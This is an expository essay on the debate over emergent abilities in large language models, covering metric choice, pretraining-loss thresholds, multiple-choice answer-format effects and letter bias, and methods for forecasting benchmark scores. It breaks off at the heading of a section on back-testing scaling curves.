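Wei's 2023 reply, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, accepted that performance on some tasks improves smoothly under a metric that gives partial credit, but denied that this makes the jump unimportant. For many tasks, people want an exact answer. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 needs 38. An answer of 37 is closer than −2.591, but partial credit for it would be arbitrary and would be a poor measure of whether the model can add.

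This reply concerns what is worth measuring, while Schaeffer and colleagues asked what causes the curve, so both can be right. A calculator that gets four digits out of five right is useless, but it may be one small improvement away from being reliable. The reply also fits arithmetic better than exams. Nobody outside a test needs a model to rank one of four letters slightly above the other three, so multiple-choice accuracy is itself a proxy.

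Wei's other main point was that a smooth substitute would be very valuable if it could predict the real score, but he had seen no substantial evidence that it could. No one had been able to use the loss measurements in the 2022 survey to forecast the accuracy of large models. The burden of proof here does fall on the critics, because if smooth progress underlies the jump, someone should be able to use it to predict when the jump will come. The same critics returned to the problem in a 2024 paper on why such predictions had remained so difficult.

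He also disputed that the jumps always go away. On the task of transliterating from the phonetic alphabet, he pointed to a large kink in the loss itself. Other BIG-Bench metrics that give partial credit also rose sharply at the same scale as exact match. He did not think that testing more model sizes would resolve the dispute. Even if a dense enough series of models showed a smooth rise, he argued, no one could predict the climb from the flat part.

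Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) criticized the substitute metrics more closely in their survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*. They give the example of 4237 + 5487 = 9724. A model that answers 2724 is only one token away from the right answer but is off by 7,000, so token edit distance rewards answers that look right, whether or not the model can add. They also found the edit-distance curves less regular than Schaeffer and colleagues had described, and objected that the claimed match with the mathematical model had no error bounds or statistical tests.

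They argued that the plots with extra test data look smooth partly because the vertical axis is logarithmic. In several of these plots, accuracy still goes from under 10% to nearly 100% between one model and the next. Logarithmic and linear axes suit different purposes. A forecaster with enough test questions could extend a line on the logarithmic plot, while someone deciding whether to use the model would care about the difference between 10% and 100%.

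Berti and colleagues also objected to how the BIG-Bench test defined a jump. The score divides the range of a family's results by the typical step from one model size to the next, and Schaeffer and colleagues counted only values above 100. A family of four models that scored 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get 8.5. Applied to the four GPT-3 results on MMLU (25.9%, 24.9%, 26.0% and 43.9%), the formula gives about 17, so one of the best-known examples of emergence would not have counted. The analysis of Wei's hand-made list doesn't depend on this cutoff. Berti and colleagues also noted that the LaMDA comparison rested on three tasks, one of which had shown no jump under the original metric either.

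One of their counterexamples is weaker than they suggest. They cite a jump in French-to-English translation, measured by BLEU, as evidence that jumps persist under continuous metrics. BLEU compares short word sequences in a translation with those in a reference text. Schaeffer and colleagues had shown in an appendix that BLEU is sharp too, because it takes a geometric mean of the match rates for sequences of one to four words, so a translation with no matching four-word sequence scores zero.

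Windows on Theory accepts the mechanism but uses it to argue against the conclusion. Many real tasks require a chain of steps that must all succeed, so accuracy on them is a product of many probabilities. People often can't break such a task into its steps before some model has solved it, so even a developer who could forecast a model's loss exactly might not be able to predict which new tasks it would solve.

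### Accounts from 2025 and 2026

Recent accounts mostly treat the argument as a partial explanation. Barez and colleagues write that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all, since researchers have also found sharp changes in continuous metrics, in the loss on single examples and inside the models. They say it is still an open question which jumps in behavior reflect a real change of mechanism. The slides for ReFORM Reading Group's *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2026), a Stanford discussion of the paper, raise the more basic question of whether many of the abilities people care about are smooth functions of token probabilities at all.

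Forecasting research has partly met Wei's demand. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) endorses Schaeffer and colleagues' argument and describes DataDecide, a project that tested 25 training corpora on small models of 14 sizes. Likelihood-based measures made results on MMLU and four other benchmarks more than 80% predictable with 0.01% of the target model's compute. Because the project compared corpora, this is mainly evidence that small models can show which training data is better, and it does not locate the point at which scores rise above chance.

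Other researchers now use the argument to check their own findings. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports that models switch back and forth between ways of responding during pretraining. The switching remained when the researchers replaced right-or-wrong marks with the difference between the probabilities of the correct and incorrect answers. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) tracks continuous statistics instead of accuracy, such as how far a model's output distribution departs from a reference distribution. Several of these changed abruptly in the same short period of training, although the loss curve showed nothing unusual. Both results make it harder to assume that a continuous measure will always change smoothly, though neither concerns the rise of exam scores with compute.

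Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) ran the most relevant experiment for exams in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. They took two small Qwen2.5 models, replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random values, and continued training on a mixture of news text and MMLU training questions. They repeated this with 80 random starts. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the mixture, the runs of the 0.5-billion-parameter model split into two groups, one near 0% accuracy and one at 25% or above. The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored around chance or better every time. The split in the smaller model also appeared when they measured the loss on the answers instead of accuracy, and it was statistically significant (p < 0.001).

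If accuracy alone had created the two groups, they should have merged when scored by loss. Instead, the answer format seems to have separated them. A model that picked one of the four letters at random would score 25%, and the runs near 0% were failing to produce a valid letter. These were also damaged models relearning a skill, unlike a family trained from scratch at increasing compute. For ordinary pretraining, Berti and colleagues cite an experiment in which MMLU's jump survived a switch to the Brier score. The researchers who ran it tie the jump to a threshold in the training loss.

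## The case that the threshold lies in the training loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) ran that experiment in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They accept that some exam scores stay at chance and then rise sharply, but they think the rise begins at a particular pretraining loss, whatever the model's size or training compute.

The argument for using loss instead of compute is that loss measures more directly how much a model has learned. Two models can use the same compute and learn different amounts, as Hoffmann and colleagues showed by varying how they divided compute between parameters and training text. Meta's 13-billion-parameter LLaMA, for instance, beat the full GPT-3 on MMLU with less compute.

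Pretraining loss does not necessarily track exam scores, so the relationship has to be measured. The loss is an average over the whole corpus, and Du and colleagues note that loss varies from document to document. An exam question may also be unlike anything in the corpus.

### Equal loss, equal score

Du and colleagues trained 31 models from scratch on one corpus, four parts English to one part Chinese, with one tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and one architecture. Three of the runs were large:

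| Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute by 6 × N × D (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 3 trillion | 2.7 × 10^22 |
| 6 billion | 3 trillion | 1.1 × 10^23 |
| 32 billion | 2.5 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 |

They saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens, roughly 200 in all. The other 28 models had between 300 million and 6 billion parameters and were trained on between 33 and 500 billion tokens. Each had a learning-rate schedule (the plan for how large the parameter updates are at each point in training) fitted to its own training length, so it was a finished model rather than a snapshot of a longer run.

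The researchers tested the models on 12 datasets, one in English and one in Chinese for each of six kinds of task. The English ones were TriviaQA (general-knowledge questions without answer options), HellaSwag (choosing the likely continuation of a described event), RACE (reading comprehension), WinoGrande (deciding which noun a pronoun refers to), MMLU, and GSM8K (school mathematics problems).

Scores from models of different sizes fell on the same curve when plotted against loss, but against compute, the three large models followed different curves for most tasks. Two families of open models, Pythia and LLaMA, showed the same pattern on other tests, although the LLaMA figures had to be read off published plots. The one exception was the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA, which did worse than smaller models at the same loss during the first tenth of its training.

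*Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) reports a similar result in small models trained on a synthetic prediction problem. Larger models acquired two abilities after fewer training examples, but models of all sizes acquired them at nearly the same loss. The exception was the smallest model, whose loss at that point was about 0.02 higher than the others' in one test.

### The turn at a loss of 2.2

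On eight of the 12 datasets, scores improved from the start as loss fell. But on MMLU, all three large models stayed near 25% until their loss had fallen to about 2.2, and then their scores climbed gradually. Scores on C-Eval, a Chinese exam much like MMLU, began to rise at about the same loss, as did scores on GSM8K and its Chinese translation.

A threshold in training loss accounts for some of the cases that a compute threshold does not. The 1.5-billion-parameter model used about as much compute over its whole training as the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3, which scored 26.0%, but the smaller model was trained on ten times as much text and passed the point where scores start to rise.

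The evidence for the turn comes from only three training runs, because none of the 28 smaller models scored clearly above chance on these four datasets. The threshold of "about 2.2" is also imprecise in terms of compute. With the exponent that Kaplan and colleagues found, lowering the loss from 2.3 to 2.2 takes about 2.4 times as much compute, so four exams that turn at roughly the same loss could still turn at quite different amounts of compute.

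Du and colleagues also calculated rank correlations, which measure how closely one ordering follows another and equal −1 if every fall in loss brings a rise in score. The correlation between loss and score was −0.996 on TriviaQA and −0.80 on MMLU. The MMLU correlation could be weaker because scores start with a long flat stretch at chance, where their order is noise, even if they follow the loss closely after that. If a share f of the checkpoints sits on the flat stretch in random order and the rest follow the loss perfectly, the correlation averages about −(1 − f³), which is −0.80 when f is 58%.

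RACE is the most informative comparison because, like MMLU, it is a multiple-choice exam that the researchers tested with solved examples in the prompt. Its scores rose from the start. Du and colleagues suggest that the two differ because MMLU is harder. A RACE question comes with an article that contains the answer, while MMLU requires knowledge from high school to professional level. They also mention grokking, in which a network suddenly generalizes long after it has fitted its training data. A language model might similarly master one pattern, such as addition, while still fitting the whole corpus badly.

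MMLU's difficulty explains why it lags behind RACE, but it is less clear why difficulty would keep the average MMLU score flat. MMLU mixes easy subjects with hard ones, and scores on the easy ones should rise above chance earlier. If the two exams were scored the same way, the comparison is also evidence against the idea that the lettered format is the only cause, because a model that couldn't connect answers to letters should have struggled with RACE too.

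### Three ways of scoring MMLU

Schaeffer and colleagues had not re-scored MMLU. Du and colleagues did, using checkpoints of their own models, and they re-scored C-Eval as well. Besides accuracy they used two continuous measures: the probability that the model gives the correct option, and the Brier score. For one question the Brier score is

(p_A − y_A)² + (p_B − y_B)² + (p_C − y_C)² + (p_D − y_D)²

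where p is the probability the model gives an option and y is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. The exam's score is the average over its questions, and lower is better.

All three measures improved once the loss fell below the threshold. The Brier score had also been improving before that, but Du and colleagues argue that this was not the hidden progress Schaeffer and colleagues expected. They give the example of two models that give the same probabilities whatever the question. One always gives option A a probability of 100%. It scores 0 when A is correct and 1 + 1 = 2 when another option is correct. Each letter is correct a quarter of the time, so its average is 0.75 × 2 = 1.5. The other model gives every option 25% and scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75 on every question. Its Brier score is half that of the first model, although neither model can identify the correct option.

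*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* treats a Brier score of 0.75 as the score of a guesser. Lower scores are better, and the paper doesn't count improvements that happen above 0.75. Before their training loss reached the threshold, the models scored no better than 0.75.

Comparing scores with that baseline can miss learning, though. The invented model from the previous section favors A by 3 units of log-probability on every question. Before it learns anything, its Brier score is 1.26. After training adds 2 units to the right option on each question, the score falls to 0.77. This improvement comes entirely from knowledge, but the score is still above 0.75 and accuracy stays at 25%.

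The probability of the correct option is the better test. It averages exactly 25% for any model that gives the same four probabilities on every question, provided that they add up to 100%, so a change in guessing habits alone can't affect it. In the invented model it rises from 25% to 43%. In Du and colleagues' models, this probability also began to rise only at the threshold, which is their best evidence that the scoring rule did not create the flat stretch. That evidence isn't conclusive, because a strong enough habit of favoring one option would hide learning from this measure too. If the invented model favored A by 8 units instead of 3, the same learning would raise the probability of the correct option by only 0.2 percentage points.

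Du and colleagues also reinterpret the LaMDA results, in which Schaeffer and colleagues had seen the jump disappear under the Brier score. They thought the values looked too low and suspect that Schaeffer and colleagues divided each score by the number of options. If so, random guessing would score 0.25 on the two tasks with two options, 0.1875 on the task with four and 0.16 on the task with five, and only the largest LaMDA model did better than that. The objection depends on a guess about how the scores were calculated, but it shows that a smoothly improving Brier curve can't be interpreted without the score for random guessing as a comparison.

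### Comparing losses between corpora

A loss of 2.2 can't be interpreted without knowing the corpus and the tokenizer that produced it. If a model's total loss on a passage is 660, a tokenizer that splits the passage into 300 tokens gives a loss of 2.2 per token, while one that splits it into 400 tokens gives 1.65. Du and colleagues acknowledge that losses from different corpora are not directly comparable, and suggest testing all models on one public set of text, with a correction for vocabulary size. The choice of text would still matter. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, found that seemingly harmless changes of set-up, including the text used to measure loss, can alter the trend.

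The training corpus matters more than the units. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) compared over 6,000 checkpoints and found that the relation between pretraining loss and loss on test questions depends mainly on the training data. The table shows the paper's 417-million-parameter Llama-architecture model, trained separately on about 8 billion tokens from each of three corpora. The last column is the loss on the text of the correct answer in the cloze format.

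| Training corpus | Loss on its own corpus | Loss on correct MMLU answers |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages) | 2.90 | 2.24 |
| The Pile (mixed sources, without copyrighted text) | 2.75 | 4.46 |
| C4 (general web pages) | 3.17 | 5.33 |

The model trained on the Pile had the lowest loss on its own corpus, but its loss on the MMLU answers was about twice that of the FineWeb-Edu model. A loss threshold found on one corpus therefore doesn't apply to another.

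With the corpus held fixed, the results support Du and colleagues. Model size hardly affected the relation between training loss and MMLU loss, and neither did replacing Llama with Mamba, an architecture that does not use attention. On the Pile, a Mamba model had the same loss as a Llama model of similar size, 2.75, and an MMLU loss of 4.51. The match was less close for a slightly smaller pair trained on FineWeb-Edu. Both models had a loss of 2.98, but the MMLU loss was 3.26 for Mamba and 3.52 for Llama.

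It may be possible to convert a loss threshold from one corpus to another. *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (Brandfonbrener, Anand and Vyas, 2024) found that the losses of models trained on different corpora with the same compute are related by a power law with an added constant.

Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation*, provide a counterexample to the rule that models with equal loss get equal scores. They took Llama 2, which had been trained almost entirely on English, and continued its pretraining on Basque text. One version of the 13-billion-parameter model saw only Basque, and the other also saw some English. Their perplexities on new Basque text were 2.79 and 2.82 respectively, so they predicted the language almost equally well. On multiple-choice tests in Basque, the version trained only on Basque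 scored 35.2% and the one that had also seen English scored 42.5%.

The cause seems to be that training on Basque alone damaged the model's ability to learn from solved examples in a prompt. Elhady and colleagues tested this with puzzles that contain no language, such as picking the largest of three numbers without being told the rule. The Basque-only model solved 29% of them and the other model solved 48%. In the 7-billion-parameter version, the damage occurred in the first few steps of training, long before the exam scores diverged.

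These were existing models adapted to a new language, and the two versions had different training data, so the result doesn't contradict what Du and colleagues found with one fixed corpus. But it shows that predicting text well and handling an exam prompt are separate skills. In ordinary pretraining they may improve together only because both benefit from more training.

### Whether the threshold can be known in advance

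Du and colleagues redefine an emergent ability as one that is absent in models with higher pretraining loss and present in models with lower loss. In their formula, the score stays at chance until the loss L falls below a threshold η, then exceeds chance by f(L), which rises as the loss falls. The definition by Wei and colleagues has the same structure but uses model size instead of loss. The formula describes the loss at which scores start to rise but does not explain why they start there.

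Berti and colleagues also object that the evidence is correlational and that loss and exam ability may have a common cause. They describe a possible mechanism from Gu and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind *OLMES*. Gu's team trained models on web text mixed with a small set of invented biographies. In their theory, a model's limited capacity goes to whatever reduces the loss most. In a small model, that is web text, so the model learns almost none of the biographies, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. As the model grows, using extra capacity on web text reduces the loss by less, and at some size the model starts to learn the biographies.

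The mechanism produces a real threshold, which appears in the validation loss as well as in accuracy. However, the threshold depends on the size of the model and the share of biographies in the training mixture. Under this mechanism, for a fixed mixture, a model below the critical size would never learn the facts, however long it trained, whereas Du and colleagues found that a small model trained on enough text can match a larger one. The smallest model in their large runs had 1.5 billion parameters, which may have been above the critical size.

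Forecasting is the harder test for the loss account. Du and colleagues write that their results, combined with the laws that connect compute to loss, can be used to predict the compute needed for a given score. This requires knowing η and f, which both come from models that have already passed the threshold. According to *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), earlier methods for forecasting task scores all assumed that the score had already begun to rise. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) reports a claim that no one can reliably forecast scores on a task without at least one model that does better than chance.

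If the threshold depends on training loss and not on model size, a developer can find it with less compute by training a small model on a great deal of text. The developer notes the loss at which the small model's MMLU score starts to rise and expects a larger model trained on the same corpus to improve from the same loss. In Du and colleagues' experiment, the 1.5-billion-parameter run took about one eighteenth of the compute of the 32-billion-parameter run. This method does not work for an ability that no model trained on that corpus has yet shown, and Du and colleagues warn that lower losses may bring no new turning points. The largest model they trained had 32 billion parameters, and the LLaMA results they used, which went up to 65 billion, did not include MMLU. A fixed loss threshold also does not explain why a little fine-tuning can move the point at which scores start to rise.

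## The case that small models fail the answer format

Fine-tuning is a short extra round of training that adapts a pretrained model to one task. A few tens of thousands of multiple-choice questions add very little to the text a model has already trained on, so they can't teach it much law or medicine. If fine-tuning on them still lifts a small model's MMLU score well above chance, the model probably already knew some of the answers but could not give them as answer letters. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) make this case in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, using 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters.

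### Fine-tuning every model on other exams

They started from a gap between older and newer models with the same training compute. To measure it, they fitted the formula

A = α × max(0, log C − c_e) + θN + r

A is accuracy, C is training compute and r is chance accuracy, which is 0.25 on MMLU. The point of emergence, c_e, is the value of log C at which scores start to rise. Below it the first term is zero, and above it each unit of log C adds α to the score. N is 1 for a model trained after November 2023 and 0 for an older one, so θ is the advantage of newer models at equal compute. With invented values of 0.2 for α, 22.1 for c_e and 0.07 for θ, and logarithms to base ten, the formula gives an older model trained with 10^23 FLOP a score of 0.25 + 0.2 × (23 − 22.1) = 43% and a newer one 50%.

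The formula assumes a curve that is flat, then straight, with a sharp corner where the two parts meet. Fitting it to points from a smooth sigmoid would also produce a value for c_e, so a fitted point of emergence does not prove that scores have a threshold.

Newer models beat older ones by 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 points on GSM8K, the school mathematics test. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues chose November 2023 as the dividing line because around then developers began to describe test-task training in their technical reports, meaning training on data that resembles an exam in form. Some developers added instructions with model answers to the pretraining text, and the developer of StableLM 2 rewrote some of its text to look more like question answering. Others chose the mixture of training text that gave better exam scores. None of these methods requires the exam's own questions, and the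 paper doesn't treat them as cheating.

Most developers keep their training data private, so the researchers could not check how much practice each model had had. Instead, they gave every model the same practice by fine-tuning it on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from the training sets of other exams. Three passes through the questions, at about 30 million tokens per pass, added about 0.0045% to the 2 trillion tokens used to pretrain the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2.

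The gap on MMLU then shrank to 0.5 points in favor of the older models, which was not statistically significant. The older models had gained far more than the newer ones, which had gained little, and some older models had risen more than ten points from chance. This is the pattern to expect if the newer models had already practiced the answer format during pretraining.

The date itself matters less than it seems. Dividing the models into those trained mainly on English and those trained on English and Chinese gave an even larger gap of about 9 points, which fine-tuning shrank to about 1 point. The researchers also produced a gap deliberately by giving older models one round of fine-tuning on the questions. These models scored 8.6 points higher than untouched copies, and another round of fine-tuning for both groups reduced the difference to 0.6 points.

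To see what practice does to the flat stretch, they took only the older models and tested them at several stages of fine-tuning:

| Multiple-choice questions seen in fine-tuning | Point of emergence on MMLU (FLOP) | R² of a straight line through all scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 × 10^22 | 0.63 |
| 6,400 | 5.6 × 10^21 | 0.80 |
| 16,000 | 1.1 × 10^21 | 0.91 |
| 64,000 | 5.6 × 10^20 | 0.95 |

With 64,000 questions, the point of emergence fell by a factor of 23, from about the compute of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model to slightly below that of the 410-million-parameter one. Scores then rose almost in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, although the researchers still scored the models by accuracy.

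### The same questions without letters

Fine-tuning changes the model, so changing only the answer format is a cleaner test. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues scored MMLU in the cloze format, the newer models' advantage fell from 6.8 points to 0.8. The newer models were better at multiple choice but did not clearly know more.

The researchers also ran the test in the other direction. ARC Challenge, a grade-school science exam, and HellaSwag both have four options, but developers had usually scored them in the cloze format. In that format, older and newer models differed by about a point or less, and neither exam had a flat stretch of scores near chance. When the researchers rewrote the exams as lettered questions, the gaps grew to 12.0 and 11.4 points, and scores stayed near chance up to somewhere between 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP, as on MMLU. The flat stretch remained when they replaced accuracy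 with the Brier score.

This is the best evidence for the format explanation, because the questions and the models are the same in both tests. It also makes contamination unlikely as the main source of the newer models' lead on MMLU, since leaked MMLU questions would not help with lettered questions about grade-school science.

The OLMES paper, by Gu and colleagues, tested 15 base models on MMLU in both formats. Eight of them appear below, with training compute calculated from the parameter and token counts listed by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues.

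| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Lettered | Cloze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 1.8 × 10^21 | 26.5% | 31.1% |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | 1.2 × 10^22 | 25.4% | 37.7% |
| StableLM 2, 1.6 billion | 1.9 × 10^22 | 40.4% | 37.1% |
| Falcon, 7 billion | 6.3 × 10^22 | 28.0% | 42.1% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 8.4 × 10^22 | 46.2% | 44.4% |
| OLMo, 7 billion, April 2024 version | 8.4 × 10^22 | 54.4% | 42.4% |
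| OLMo, 7 billion, first version | 1.1 × 10^23 | 28.3% | 40.5% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 7.2 × 10^23 | 66.6% | 51.1% |

The cloze scores never fall by more than 2 points from one row to the next, while the lettered scores fall by as much as 26 points and rise by as much as 38. The larger Pythia used nearly seven times as much compute as the smaller one. It scored slightly lower in the lettered format but 6.6 points higher in the cloze format, so the lettered scores alone don't show any benefit from the extra compute.

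The two OLMo models show how much the lettered score depends on the training data. The later version used less compute and scored only 2 points higher in the cloze format, but its lettered score was nearly twice as high. Its developer had added instruction data to the pretraining text. StableLM 2 used less than a third of Falcon's compute and scored 5 points lower in the cloze format, but 12 points higher in the lettered one.

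A model can also pick up the lettered format partway through pretraining. Gu and colleagues tracked the later OLMo on MMLU's validation questions and found that its lettered score stayed at chance until it had processed about 400 billion tokens, although its cloze score was informative before then. Those tokens correspond to about 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP, close to the point of emergence that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found for older models. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) reports that multiple choice also came later in another training run. The model could complete a sentence with a fact from about 70,000 training steps, answer an open question from 85,000 and handle multiple choice from 99,000. Multiple choice took only about 40% more training than sentence completion, but a negated form of it took until 868,000 steps.

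OLMES tests every model in both formats and keeps the better score, because neither format suits every model. Strong models do much worse in the cloze format, which cannot show them all the options. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored 60.7% on MMLU in that format and 79.8% with letters. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on the next OLMo family, follows the same rule. Keeping the better score lets a developer compare a weak model with a strong one, but a curve drawn from such scores switches from one measure to another partway.

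A cloze score above chance can also come partly from wording rather than knowledge, because the correct option may read more naturally after the question and a model that predicts text well would pick up on that. But this effect would have to account for the 12.7 points by which the larger Pythia beat guessing, and it does not explain why the same model gets nothing from the options when they are listed.

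### The preference for A

A model that can't use the answer format still has to give some letter, and small models often give the same one every time. *A Study on Large Language Models' Limitations in Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2024) tested small open models, most of which answered A. When the researchers shuffled the options, 11 of 13 models kept answering A. The suggested reason is that "a" is also a common word in ordinary English text, which makes the token more probable.

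Shuffling the content of the options doesn't show whether a model picks an answer because of its letter or because it comes first. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023), an earlier paper by Dominguez-Olmedo and two co-authors, separated these effects by randomizing both the order of the options and their letters. The preference for A was generally stronger than the preference for the first option, especially in models with less than a few billion parameters. The test used survey questions rather than exams, but the 2025 paper cites the result to help explain why small models do badly on lettered exams.

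Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, traced this kind of bias in 20 models mainly to the probability that a model gives each letter regardless of the options. They proposed estimating this probability by moving the options around among the letters on a small number of questions, then removing its effect from the model's answers to the remaining questions.

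The invented model from earlier sections scores about 25% because it favors A by 3 units of log-probability, which outweighs the 2 units it adds to every right option. The correction would remove those 3 units, and the model would then answer every question correctly. The correction wouldn't help a model that hasn't learned to connect an option's text to its letter, because that model's letter probabilities contain no information about the options. Both kinds of model score about 25%, so the exam score can't show which failure a small model has.

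Not all models favor A. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) found that some instead avoid D, and Gu and colleagues mention weak models that favor B. *RBCorr* (2026) tested more recent models and found that they spread their answers to four-option questions relatively evenly. Larger and instruction-tuned models usually did so more evenly than smaller and base ones. Letter bias is therefore a plausible cause of flat scores in the small base models of 2020 to 2023, but a less plausible one in later models.

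### Forecasting with fine-tuned small models

If fine-tuning moves the point of emergence towards smaller models, a developer might use small models to work out where it lies for larger ones. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* describes a method for this. The researchers used OpenLLaMA, an open family with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters and saved checkpoints. They measured scale by pretraining loss L, as Du and colleagues did, and gave the curve the same sharp corner that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did:

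score = floor + slope × max(0, E − L)

Scores start to rise once the loss falls below E. The researchers fine-tuned checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter model on random portions of a task's data. The more examples a checkpoint saw, the higher E became, which means that weaker models could leave chance. They described the shift with a formula they call an emergence law:

E(D) = k × (log D)^a + b

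where D is the number of fine-tuning examples and k, a and b are fitted constants. To forecast when an ordinary model will leave chance, they set D to the number of solved examples in its prompt, which is five for MMLU, and read off E. The 7- and 13-billion-parameter models then served as a check, because their later checkpoints had left chance on all the tasks.

The four tasks were MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning with five options) and CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical). MMLU has no training set of its own, so the researchers fine-tuned the models on its test questions and scored them on its validation questions.

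| Task | Error in the forecast loss | How far ahead the forecast worked |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.041 | 4.3 times the compute |
| GSM8K | 0.022 | 3.9 times |
| CoLA | 0.064 | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.003 | 1.9 times |

The errors come from fits to all the selected 3-billion-parameter checkpoints. For the last column, the researchers removed the most advanced checkpoints one by one and compared the training compute of the best remaining checkpoint with that of the earliest model to score above chance.

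A forecast counted as successful if it came within 0.1 of the true loss, which is a generous margin. On MMLU, scores began to rise at a loss of 1.81. With the exponent that Kaplan and colleagues found, lowering the loss from 1.91 to 1.81 takes about 2.9 times as much compute, not far short of the forecast's full reach of 4.3 times. At that reach, the error was 0.076, but removing one more checkpoint raised it to 0.66, which makes the forecast useless. The paper itself compares its reach unfavorably with the 1,000-fold forecasts that OpenAI has made for abilities already above chance.

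Still, this forecast uses models that score at chance. Wei had asked for such a forecast, and extending the accuracy curve can't provide one. The method also identified the better of two training corpora from the small models alone. It predicted that OpenLLaMA's second version, trained on different text, would rise above chance on MMLU at a higher loss than the first, and it did when the researchers measured both on the same outside text. The forecast for APPS, a difficult programming test, remains unchecked because it put the point of emergence for a Llama 2 model at around 325 billion parameters, and Meta's largest had 70 billion.

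### Whether fine-tuning changes what the exam measures

A model fine-tuned on 64,000 exam questions is a specialist, and its score may be a poor measure of the general-purpose model it came from. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues agree that it is a specialist, but suggest that people sometimes need one, for example to label legal documents. The objection matters more in the dispute about emergence. If the fine-tuning questions taught the small models facts, the flat stretch could reflect a real lack of knowledge that the extra training corrected.

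Two results count against the idea that the extra training taught small models new facts. Small models score above chance in the cloze format without any extra training. Newer models gained little from training on the same questions, though new facts ought to have helped them too.

GSM8K is a more serious problem for the format explanation. Models answer its questions by writing out their working and then a number, so there are no letters to get wrong. But fine-tuning on 320,000 practice problems also lowered its point of emergence, from 2.2 × 10^22 FLOP to 1.3 × 10^21. A shift on MMLU after fine-tuning therefore does not by itself show that letters were the obstacle. The evidence for that has to come from comparing answer formats.

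*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* reports that the point of emergence on MMLU was about the same with five solved examples in the prompt as with none. The examples should have helped if small models only needed to be shown how the exam works. Training a short sequence of numbers to place before the prompt, without changing the model, did not move the point of emergence either. Changing the model's own parameters did, even when the researchers allowed only a very restricted kind of change. They say they do not know whether fine-tuning brings out an existing ability or speeds up a change that further pretraining would have caused.

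Practice on questions with four options also does not fully prepare models for questions with more. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the exam, has ten options per question, while the fine-tuning questions mostly had four. Fine-tuning reduced the newer models' lead on MMLU-Pro only from 3.6 points to 2.4. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues removed six wrong options from each question, the lead fell from 4.9 points to 1.6 and was no longer statistically significant.

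Even with the most practice, the fit for MMLU still has a point of emergence at 5.6 × 10^20 FLOP, so trouble with the format explains where scores start to rise better than it explains why they are flat before that. The evidence for this remaining threshold is thin, because only two of the 56 models, the Pythias with 70 million and 160 million parameters, were trained with less compute. Two models are too few to show whether scores below the threshold are flat or rising too slowly to measure.

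## The case that average scores follow a predictable curve

Other researchers leave aside where the rise begins and try to forecast the scores of larger models from those of models that already score above chance. Wei and colleagues had argued that nobody can extrapolate from flat scores. These researchers claim that once scores begin to rise, the average over many tasks follows an S-shaped curve smooth enough to extrapolate.

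### From model size to expected loss

David Owen of Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, published a test of this claim in 2023. He gathered MMLU and BIG-Bench results that covered five orders of magnitude of compute, from 11 model architectures at 36 sizes.

To correct for differences in how developers divided compute between parameters and text, Owen used a scaling law to estimate each model's pretraining loss from its parameter count N and token count D. He then calculated the model's scaled compute, which is the compute that a model with the best balance of N and D would need to reach the same loss.

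The formula of Hoffmann and colleagues shows the effect. With the constants they fitted, it reads

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

and it gives these values for the two DeepMind models:

| Model | Compute by 6 × N × D (FLOP) | Estimated loss | Scaled compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher, 280 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens | 5.0 × 10^23 | 1.99 | 1.3 × 10^23 |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 5.9 × 10^23 | 1.94 | 4.9 × 10^23 |

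Gopher was trained on too little text for its size, and a better-balanced model could have matched its loss with about a quarter of the compute. Adjusting for this puts Gopher about 0.6 orders of magnitude below Chinchilla in effective compute. On a curve that rises 10 to 20 points per order of magnitude, that difference is enough to account for the gap of more than seven points between their MMLU scores.

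The loss is estimated from N and D alone, so two models of the same size and training length get the same value even if one was trained on much better text. Differences in data quality therefore appear as scatter around the curve.

Owen fitted a sigmoid to the scores against scaled compute. He used simple curves with few parameters because he had only tens of data points per task, and a flexible curve can fit so few points closely but extrapolate badly.

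### Back-testing the curve

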